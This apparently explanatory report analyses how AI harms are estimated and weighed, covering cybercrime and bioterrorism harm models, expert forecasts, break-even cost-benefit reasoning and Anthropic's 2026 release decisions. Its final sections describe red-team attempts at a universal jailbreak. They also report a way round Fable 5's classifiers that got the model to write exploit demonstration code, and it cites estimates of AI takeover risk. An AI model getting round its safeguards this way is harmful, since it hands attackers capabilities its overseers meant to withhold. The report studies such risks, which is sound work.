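The available tests aren't enough to estimate expected harm. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and find that most tests measure knowledge used in the first and third stages. No test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by outsiders and relevant to the whole process. They conclude that the evidence needed for a threshold, chiefly expert estimates for the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, doesn't yet exist.

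*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted bioterrorism. It assumes that AI helps with planning an attack and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which Righetti equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

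Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the extra 0.85 per cent chance gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Anyone who thinks a typical epidemic would kill a tenth as many can divide the 12,000 by ten. Eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they also had no record of such attacks to check against.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

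*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The experts also thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their safeguards against tampering and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

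The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. In Parry and colleagues' survey, which asked a similar question, the median was also 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, 0.005 per cent means 5 expected deaths a year and 1 per cent means 1,000. Whether a precaution seems wasteful or essential could depend on which estimate is used.

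Nobody can yet check the epidemic forecasts, but some related predictions have already proved wrong, in opposite directions. Most people in the study by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the top virologists' test scores only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Parry and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices with practical work in Active Site's laboratory.

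The o3 result also raises doubts about the conditional forecasts. The earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI passed that test. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI had passed it, and their median was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups and questions differed, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that when an event people imagined happens, they may raise their estimates less than they said they would.

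After Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the laboratory result and saw one another's forecasts, their answers were much closer together, with a median of 0.2 per cent. They may have learned from the evidence, or the outliers may have moved towards everyone else.

### Whether a guess is better in numbers

Critics of these models can first object to their false precision. Anterola and colleagues reached their figure of $67.9 billion by multiplying point estimates, without carrying the uncertainty in those estimates through to the total. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the total could be about seven times too high or too low. The true figure could then be anywhere from about $10 billion to $450 billion.

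Attackers also respond to what developers do. The limit on Model X prevented $100 million of added harm and left $25 million. If criminals switched to an equally good open-weight model and caused half of the prevented harm anyway, $75 million would remain. If break-ins become easier, attackers may also choose richer victims, which would raise the harm per successful attack. Anterola and colleagues add that agents could let one criminal launch far more attacks than any human could, which would make their estimate of attempts too low.

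The most serious omission is AI's benefit to defenders, which Anterola and colleagues set at zero. They do test what happens if AI defences prevent part of the added harm from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. Preventing three-quarters of it would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. But defenders can also use AI against crime that would have happened anyway. If they prevented 14 per cent of the existing $500 billion in harm, the net harm would be zero. Lukosiute and colleagues say AI's overall effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial.

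Defenders of the method reply that a decision made without a model also depends on guesses. An executive who calls a release "acceptably safe" is relying on unstated assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they will succeed. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The criticisms of the $67.9 billion figure support this argument, because anyone can change an assumption in the published tables and recalculate the total.

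New evidence can then correct the guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics, which tre
 an expert's estimate as a starting belief and adjust it as data arrive. Suppose an expert believes that 3 per cent of ransomware attempts with Model X succeed, and is as confident as if she had seen three successes in 100 attempts. Investigators examine 200 real attempts and find two successes. Her new estimate is five in 300, or 1.7 per cent, and her estimate of the added harm falls from $125 million to $25 million.

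That correction depends on someone collecting the data. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues suggest insurance claims, victim surveys, and audits of how often vetting lets the wrong people through. Until those figures replace the guesses, a developer can use the model to see which assumptions its decision depends on, but shouldn't treat the total as a forecast. For biological attacks, there may never be enough cases to correct the estimates, however carefully researchers question experts.

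## Cost-benefit analysis when the chance of harm is unknown

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The method needs a probability for each uncertain harm, and nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst AI harms. An analyst can still work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost, and ask whether the true chance could plausibly be that high.

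### From a list of effects to a single sum

The analyst lists everyone's gains and losses from a decision, compared with what would happen without it. She puts a money value on each effect, discounts later effects, and adds everything up. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $100 million in ten years is worth about $82 million today.

Wages give a value for working time, but deaths have no market price. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million. Economists infer this figure from the small risks people trade for money, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

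Analysts tend to leave AI harms out of the total when their chance is unknown, because valuing an uncertain loss means multiplying its size by its chance. Suppose a rule for models like Model X costs $15 million a year, prevents ten break-ins a year at $1 million each, and makes an AI-assisted epidemic less likely. The analyst counts the prevented break-ins as a $10 million benefit. Nobody knows how much less likely the epidemic becomes, so she marks that benefit "not quantified" and adds nothing for it. The rule appears to lose $5 million a year, even if its main purpose was to prevent the epidemic.

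Insurers normally get their probabilities from past claims, but according to an interview published by EconoFact (2026), they have not yet had many losses or claims from AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. That exercise could give better estimates of how much a disaster would cost, even if the probability remained a guess.

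### Break-even analysis

Suppose that delaying a model's release by three months costs $20 billion in lost benefits and halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance was 10 per cent, the delay removes 5 percentage points of it, which is worth $50 billion. If the chance was 1 per cent, the delay is worth only $5 billion. The break-even point is 4 per cent, from this formula:

break-even chance = cost of the precaution ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

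If the loss is ten times larger, the break-even chance is ten times smaller. The break-even chance also depends on how much of the risk the delay removes.

| Effect of the delay | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | Pays above 4% | Pays above 0.4% |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth | Pays above 20% | Pays above 2% |
| Cuts the risk by a hundredth | Never pays | Pays above 20% |

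People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even point. At $10 million per life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a $1 trillion loss, and the break-even probability is 4 per cent. Most respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey were far below that. Their median forecast for a human-caused epidemic at least that deadly was 0.3 per cent. But if such an epidemic would typically kill a million people, the break-even probability drops to 0.4 per cent. The median forecast is just below that, and the most worried quarter of respondents are above it, so the result would depend on whose forecast is used. The forecasts also include epidemics that people cause without AI, so the share due to any one model would be smaller.

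A delay is worth its cost only if someone uses the time to make the disaster less likely or less severe. The developer could improve its safeguards, for example, or help companies fix their software. If the same disaster happens three months later, discounting at 2 per cent a year makes the postponement worth about $5 billion even when the disaster is certain, far less than the $20 billion cost. Competitors also limit what a delay can achieve. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a dangerous ability falls after one laboratory has demonstrated it, which gives more and more actors a reason to acquire it.

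In a 2025 RAND report, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied similar reasoning to precautions in general. They explored, in RAND's words, "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a precaution costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of a $10 billion accident, it pays when the yearly chance of the accident is above 1 per cent. For a $100 million accident, the same precaution would only break even if the accident were certain to happen every year.

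*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that smaller accidents could become routine as companies connect AI agents to complex systems, and that together they could cancel out much of AI's benefit. A company that gains $10 billion a year from AI and loses $4 billion to accidents is worse off than a more careful rival that gains $8 billion and loses $1 billion. Frequent accidents are easier to analyse than rare ones, because companies can count them after a few years.

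### Jones's case for spending at least 1 per cent of GDP

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, $100,000 is more than 5 per cent of output each year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

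The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when money removes only part of it, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and prevention. If s is the share of income spent on prevention, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first uses cautious numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent, and a life worth 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying them gives the share of income the person should spend on prevention, which is 1.8 per cent.

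In the full model, there is a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. Stanford's business school estimates that 1 per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). All of these calculations leave out the value of future generations.

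A third of the runs supported spending nothing, which happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones calculates that if spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount would fall from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero. The 65 per cent figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that prevention is worthwhile. For example, the simulations treat every level of extinction risk between 0 and 2 per cent as equally likely.

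The January 2025 draft also appears to contain an arithmetic problem. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at today's output. Under the draft's assumptions, this would cut the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the main case would support no spending, and even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the risk were above about 2.4 per cent.

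Jones's conclusion could still be right. The paper cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the first dollar spent on prevention would buy about $2 worth of safety even after the correction. But the argument would then depend on a risk several times larger than the 1 per cent Jones uses to introduce it.

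A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) raises a different objection, that some charities can save lives for far less than $10 million each. This gives donors a good reason to compare AI safety with other causes. It doesn't refute Jones, because a government can fund both and already uses the $10 million figure for other safety rules. But passing a cost-benefit test shows only that a precaution is better than taking no precaution, and another use of the money may be better.

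### What giving up AI agents would have to achieve

RAND has also calculated a break-even point starting from AI's benefits. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy that limits AI to assisting people with one that allows agents that can do people's jobs and copy themselves. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average from 2025 to 2045. Giving up agents would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP.

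Jones's starting figures can be used to convert that range roughly into extinction risk. If each percentage point of risk costs $100,000 per person, or about 1.2 years of output, giving up agents would have to lower the risk by between 1 and 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who think agents carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction could easily conclude that giving them up is worthwhile, but those who put the risk at 0.1 per cent could not.

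The benefit estimate is also uncertain. The model assumes that developers solve the safety problems of agents. A few extreme runs raise the average addition to growth to 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 in the median run. In some runs, the economy with agents becomes hundreds of times larger or more.

The value of that growth depends on how much people care about becoming richer. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction would be worth running for growth of 10 per cent a year. The answer was as high as 33 per cent under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, but 2 per cent or less if it loses its value faster. If AI also halved death rates, even someone in the second case would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because AI might save them from dying of something else.

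### How well precautions work

All these calculations need an estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk, and there is little evidence on which to base that estimate. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* used forecasts from a 2022 tournament and found that even low estimates of risk justify high spending, but only if cost-effective precautions exist.

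Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the main scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, a reduction of about a third. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent, a reduction of just under half. These reductions result from how productive the model assumes safety research to be.

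*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests this assumption by varying the productivity of safety research from a tenth of its estimated value to twice that value. Across that range, rules that guarantee safety research a minimum share of computing power lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If such a rule cost $20 billion and a catastrophe caused a loss of $1 trillion, even the smallest of these reductions would easily justify the rule. But catastrophe is likely to begin with in this model, so nobody can apply these reductions to a risk of 1 per cent.

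Expert opinion about legal precautions is less encouraging. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts, who expressed limited optimism about most of the measures. The experts answered in early 2025, before the most recent models and proposals. Their doubts about laws also don't show that technical safeguards would fail.

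### Counting the cost of a rule

The cost of a precaution can seem much easier to estimate, because an official can multiply hours by wages. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) analyses an official estimate that California commissioned of the cost of new privacy rules. The rules would make some businesses assess the risks of using personal data and let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions.

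The economists assumed that risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They didn't know how many businesses the rule would cover, so they calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the 52,326 candidates. The totals were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and the average was $207 million. They expected each later year to cost between 15 and 30 per cent as much.

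Rinehart then added up ten years of costs, discounted at 2 per cent a year. His totals are about ten times the sum of the official yearly figures.

| Rule | First year | Each later year | Ten-year sum of those figures | Rinehart's ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | $207m | $31m to $62m | $0.5bn to $0.7bn | $4bn to $7bn |
| Automated decisions | $835m | $125m to $250m | $1.9bn to $2.9bn | $18bn to $28bn |

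The official figures could also be wrong. Rinehart fairly objects to averaging the three scenarios, since a business is either covered or not, and notes that outside consultants charge much more than $56.40 an hour. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their estimates for a first risk assessment were 400 to 580 hours from Claude and Grok, and 90 to 250 from ChatGPT. He takes the results as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but the chatbots' estimates are guesses too. Recording how long businesses actually take would provide better evidence.

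We can't tell from either set of figures whether the rules are worthwhile, and Rinehart does not claim otherwise. By the official figures, the two rules would cost about $230 million to $360 million a year, or $6 to $9 for each of California's 39 million residents. They would be worth the cost if the added privacy and protection from unfair decisions were worth at least that much to the average resident.

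Because AI's benefits are easier to count than its harms, some worry that mandatory cost-benefit review could defeat rules for the most advanced models. American federal agencies generally have to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, and a White House office reviews the results. An agency would count compliance hours and the lost benefits of AI as costs of a rule, but it may have no figure for the disasters the rule would prevent, which count as benefits.

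In practice, the review seems less of an obstacle than this suggests. Agencies have withdrawn only about 6 per cent of rules during White House review, often for political or other reasons. Opponents win about 30 per cent of their court challenges to rules, but courts decide most of these cases on procedure or the agency's legal powers. When judges have examined an agency's economic analysis, they have usually asked only whether the agency gave reasons for its choices. For example, they accepted a rule meant to help prevent financial crises even though the agency had described the benefits only in words.

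An agency writing a rule for AI could therefore explain why it can't give a probability and publish a break-even figure instead. That might not always be enough, because some judges have recently deferred less to agencies, and a president who opposes regulation can use the review to block a rule whatever its analysis shows.

### An open-weight release with guesses on both sides

Sometimes the precaution also reduces safety in some respects. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a forum post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models, rather than keeping them behind strong safeguards, would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. It still concludes that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

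The estimate of deaths starts from Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people. The post's guess is that the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a larger increase or some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted attacks by lone individuals was 12,000 deaths, about an eighth of 100,000.

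At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. According to the post, the ordinary benefits of open weights are probably not that large. It argues for release because open weights could reduce a different danger, that future AI systems could escape human control. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how models work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post estimates the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and the expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at about 20 per cent of humanity, but it gives no figure for how much open weights would reduce these risks.

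A break-even calculation can show how large the reduction would have to be. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a release that causes 100,000 deaths breaks even if it lowers those expected deaths by one part in 16,000. The required reduction is very small, which may explain why the post comes out in favour. But the post acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders build more powerful AI. If this raised the expected deaths by one part in 16,000, the release would cause 200,000 deaths in total. No study could detect a change that small in either direction.

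The result also depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.02 per cent of humanity on average would have to believe that the release would cut those deaths by about 6 per cent just to break even, which is a much stronger claim about what outside researchers could achieve.

Despite its conclusion, the post does not recommend campaigning for such releases, and it calls making one "a unilateral and aggressive action". It suggests that a better option is for AI companies to give outside safety researchers better access to their models. This could provide much of the safety benefit without giving everyone the weights, so the benefits of open weights would be much smaller. Companies that do publish weights could remove virology from the training data, which might cut the danger by half or more, according to a guess in the post.

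### Objections to adding everything up

Critics object that the most extreme outcomes dominate the sum. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, a loss valued at $8 trillion. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is $80 billion. No one has evidence that can distinguish the two probabilities, yet either figure could outweigh everything else in the analysis.

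Leaving out extreme outcomes can also skew the analysis. Kolt (2024) points to Covid-19 as an example of the harm that can come from overlooking rare catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the people who might live in the distant future. They say that counting those future people would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand. An analyst can also calculate the total with and without the extreme outcome. If a precaution pays for itself by preventing ordinary fraud and break-ins, people can adopt it without first settling the chance of extinction.

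A second problem is that gains and losses often fall on different people. Suppose Model X brings its users and their employers $37.5 million a year and leads to 30 break-ins that cost small companies $1 million each. The net gain is $7.5 million, but some of the 30 companies may go bankrupt. Jackson's scenarios leave out such differences within a country, as the paper acknowledges. Kolt adds that AI developers have little reason to prevent harms spread across society, because they do not bear the losses.

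Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That helps the 30 companies only if someone actually pays them, for instance through insurance or a legal duty on the developer. An analyst can instead give the losses more weight. If each dollar lost by a small company counts as $1.50, the break-ins cost $45 million and the release fails the test. Any choice of weight, including counting every dollar equally, is a moral judgement.

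The deepest objection is that some harms shouldn't be traded for money at all. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks that people accept for themselves, usually in return for some benefit. Someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have agreed to the risk or gained anything from it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation, and that governments have not yet agreed on a level for AI.

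Defenders of the method reply that every safety decision implies a price on life. A government that rejects a $1 billion precaution expected to save 50 lives has implicitly valued them at less than $20 million each. This is true, but it doesn't show that economists should choose the price. The public, through its representatives, could first set a limit on the risk, and analysts could then look for the cheapest way to stay within it.

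*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes a maximum risk and a deadline for new AI abilities as given, tests whether any policy can meet both, and then compares what customers lose under the policies that do. No one has to put a price on a life, but the result still depends on how productive safety research is. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the estimated value, customers lose 4.1 per cent of five years' AI services when both limits are met. If it can rule out only productivity below 69 per cent of that value, they lose 13 per cent. If the research might be only half as productive as estimated, no policy in the model can guarantee meeting both limits.

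## How release decisions weighed the evidence in 2026

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic limited access to one line of its models, then widened it, and then switched two of the models off for nearly three weeks in response to a government order. All three decisions depended on the models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers.

| Decision | Evidence of benefit | Evidence of harm | Comparison | Not known |
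|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: limit Mythos Preview to selected defenders | Flaws found in important software | Tests of hacking ability | Earlier models | How soon attackers would have a similar model |
| 9 June: put Fable 5 on general release with safeguards | Benchmarks and customers' accounts | Attempts to get past the safeguards | Models already on sale | How often the safeguards would fail, or block legitimate work |
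| 12 June: suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days of public use | One reported way round the safeguards | At least eight other models, which Anthropic tested afterwards | What else the same method might have unlocked |

### Mythos Preview and the 10,000 flaws

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could then repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. The case for caution rested on hacking tests, including those that Epoch AI later reviewed.

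Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Outsiders can't count the fixes themselves, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

Flaws in open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic scans that software separately and publishes the results. By May the model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and judged 91 per cent real and 62 per cent both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75.

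The totals for flaws of every severity come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

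The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still open tripled. The true rise may be slightly larger, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November count. Anthropic says people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Critics think the programme has achieved little. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6 per cent.

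That comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 are candidates, many of them unchecked, and maintainers can't be blamed for not patching flaws they haven't been told about. VulnCheck also counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 patches. But even using the dashboard's count and only the reported flaws, seven out of eight were still unpatched as far as Anthropic knew.

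### What defenders would have found anyway

Nobody ran a trial in which some software teams used Mythos Preview and others worked without it. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The change of model probably explains much of the increase, but the two searches may also have differed in effort. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Mozilla's wider campaign to secure Firefox took more than 100 developers about two months.

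pancake is the pseudonym of the programmer who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing software. He had already used an OpenAI tool to find flaws in it and had fixed them all. A scan by Anthropic then produced 372 more reports, and he spotted no false alarms among them. This suggests that Mythos found flaws that a strong rival had missed, though he also gives credit to Anthropic's system for running the model and checking its results.

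The maintainer of curl, the heavily audited library that Epoch AI discussed, had a very different experience. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Both projects had used AI tools before, so earlier scanning alone doesn't explain why Mythos helped one so much more than the other.

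VulnCheck cited 1,654 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that these duplicates are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the count doesn't measure what others found. An earlier VulnCheck post has better evidence, which is that someone had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

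Weaker models would have found some of the other flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that many models already on sale can find large numbers of flaws, and says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks.

The number of flaws found also doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security. Suppose the partners fix 6,000 of their 10,000 flaws, that attackers would have targeted 5 per cent of those, and that defenders would have fixed half of the targeted flaws in time without Mythos Preview. The programme then stops attackers from using 150 flaws. If the partners fix only one flaw in eight, as open-source maintainers have, the number falls to about 31. Each of those flaws might have led to one break-in or to thousands.

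VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the programme had worked and defenders had repaired most of them first.

The May update describes one specific loss that the model helped prevent, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank, but nobody can say whether the bank's other checks would have caught it.

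The decision disadvantaged everyone left out. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, but expected that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Ordinary customers also went without the model's other abilities, such as programming, and Anthropic published no estimate of how much they lost as a result.

### Fable 5 and the price of a false alarm

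In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later it put Claude Fable 5 on general release. It says it had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before, but the two announcements don't show what was missing on 2 June and ready on 9 June.

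Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but it has different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and its answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead when the classifiers flag something.

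The argument for release was about marginal risk. If the safeguards hold, an attacker who uses Fable 5 gets only the hacking help that Opus 4.8 already offers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models".

The main evidence for this was that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The testers, who included the US government, AISI and private firms, spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic still expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it also kept customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and stop misuse.

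The published evidence of benefit was weaker than what a productivity trial would provide. AWS (2026) called Claude Fable 5 the best available model on nearly all tested benchmarks, but AWS sells access to it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* relays Anthropic's account that the model compressed months of engineering work for one customer, the payments company Stripe. Neither source measures how much more people get done with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, which costs half as much.

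Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Whether the margin is too large depends on how much harm is done by blocking harmless requests and how much by allowing dangerous ones.

Suppose users make a million security-related requests a day, 100 of them from criminals. A loose setting blocks 90 of those 100, along with 10,000 harmless requests. A strict setting blocks 99, along with 50,000 harmless requests. The strict setting therefore stops nine more criminal requests but blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. If each harmless request blocked wastes five minutes of a user's time, valued at $40 an hour, the lost time is worth about $133,000 a day, or about $15,000 for each extra criminal request stopped. The strict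 setting is worth it only if such a request would cause more than $15,000 of harm on average.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces how much users lose from each false alarm, because they still get an answer. To calculate the total loss, Anthropic would need to know how many harmless requests it blocks and how much worse the replacement answers are. Its public account of the decision includes neither figure.

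### The June suspension

On the evening of 12 June, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to do so. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says the government's order gave no details of the concern.

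Anthropic replied that the same help was available elsewhere. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

This is the most direct measurement of marginal risk in any of the three decisions, and good evidence that the reported results added little danger. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the answer, though outsiders could repeat the tests.

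The fact that weaker models could give the same answer is limited evidence about the bypass itself, because someone who gets past a safeguard may ask only for something easy. The government needed to know whether the same method would work for something hard. Anthropic says it would not, because the method reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, found both "extraordinarily strong".

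On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

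Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attack. If that is wrong, the classifier might not be enough, since an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about misuse.

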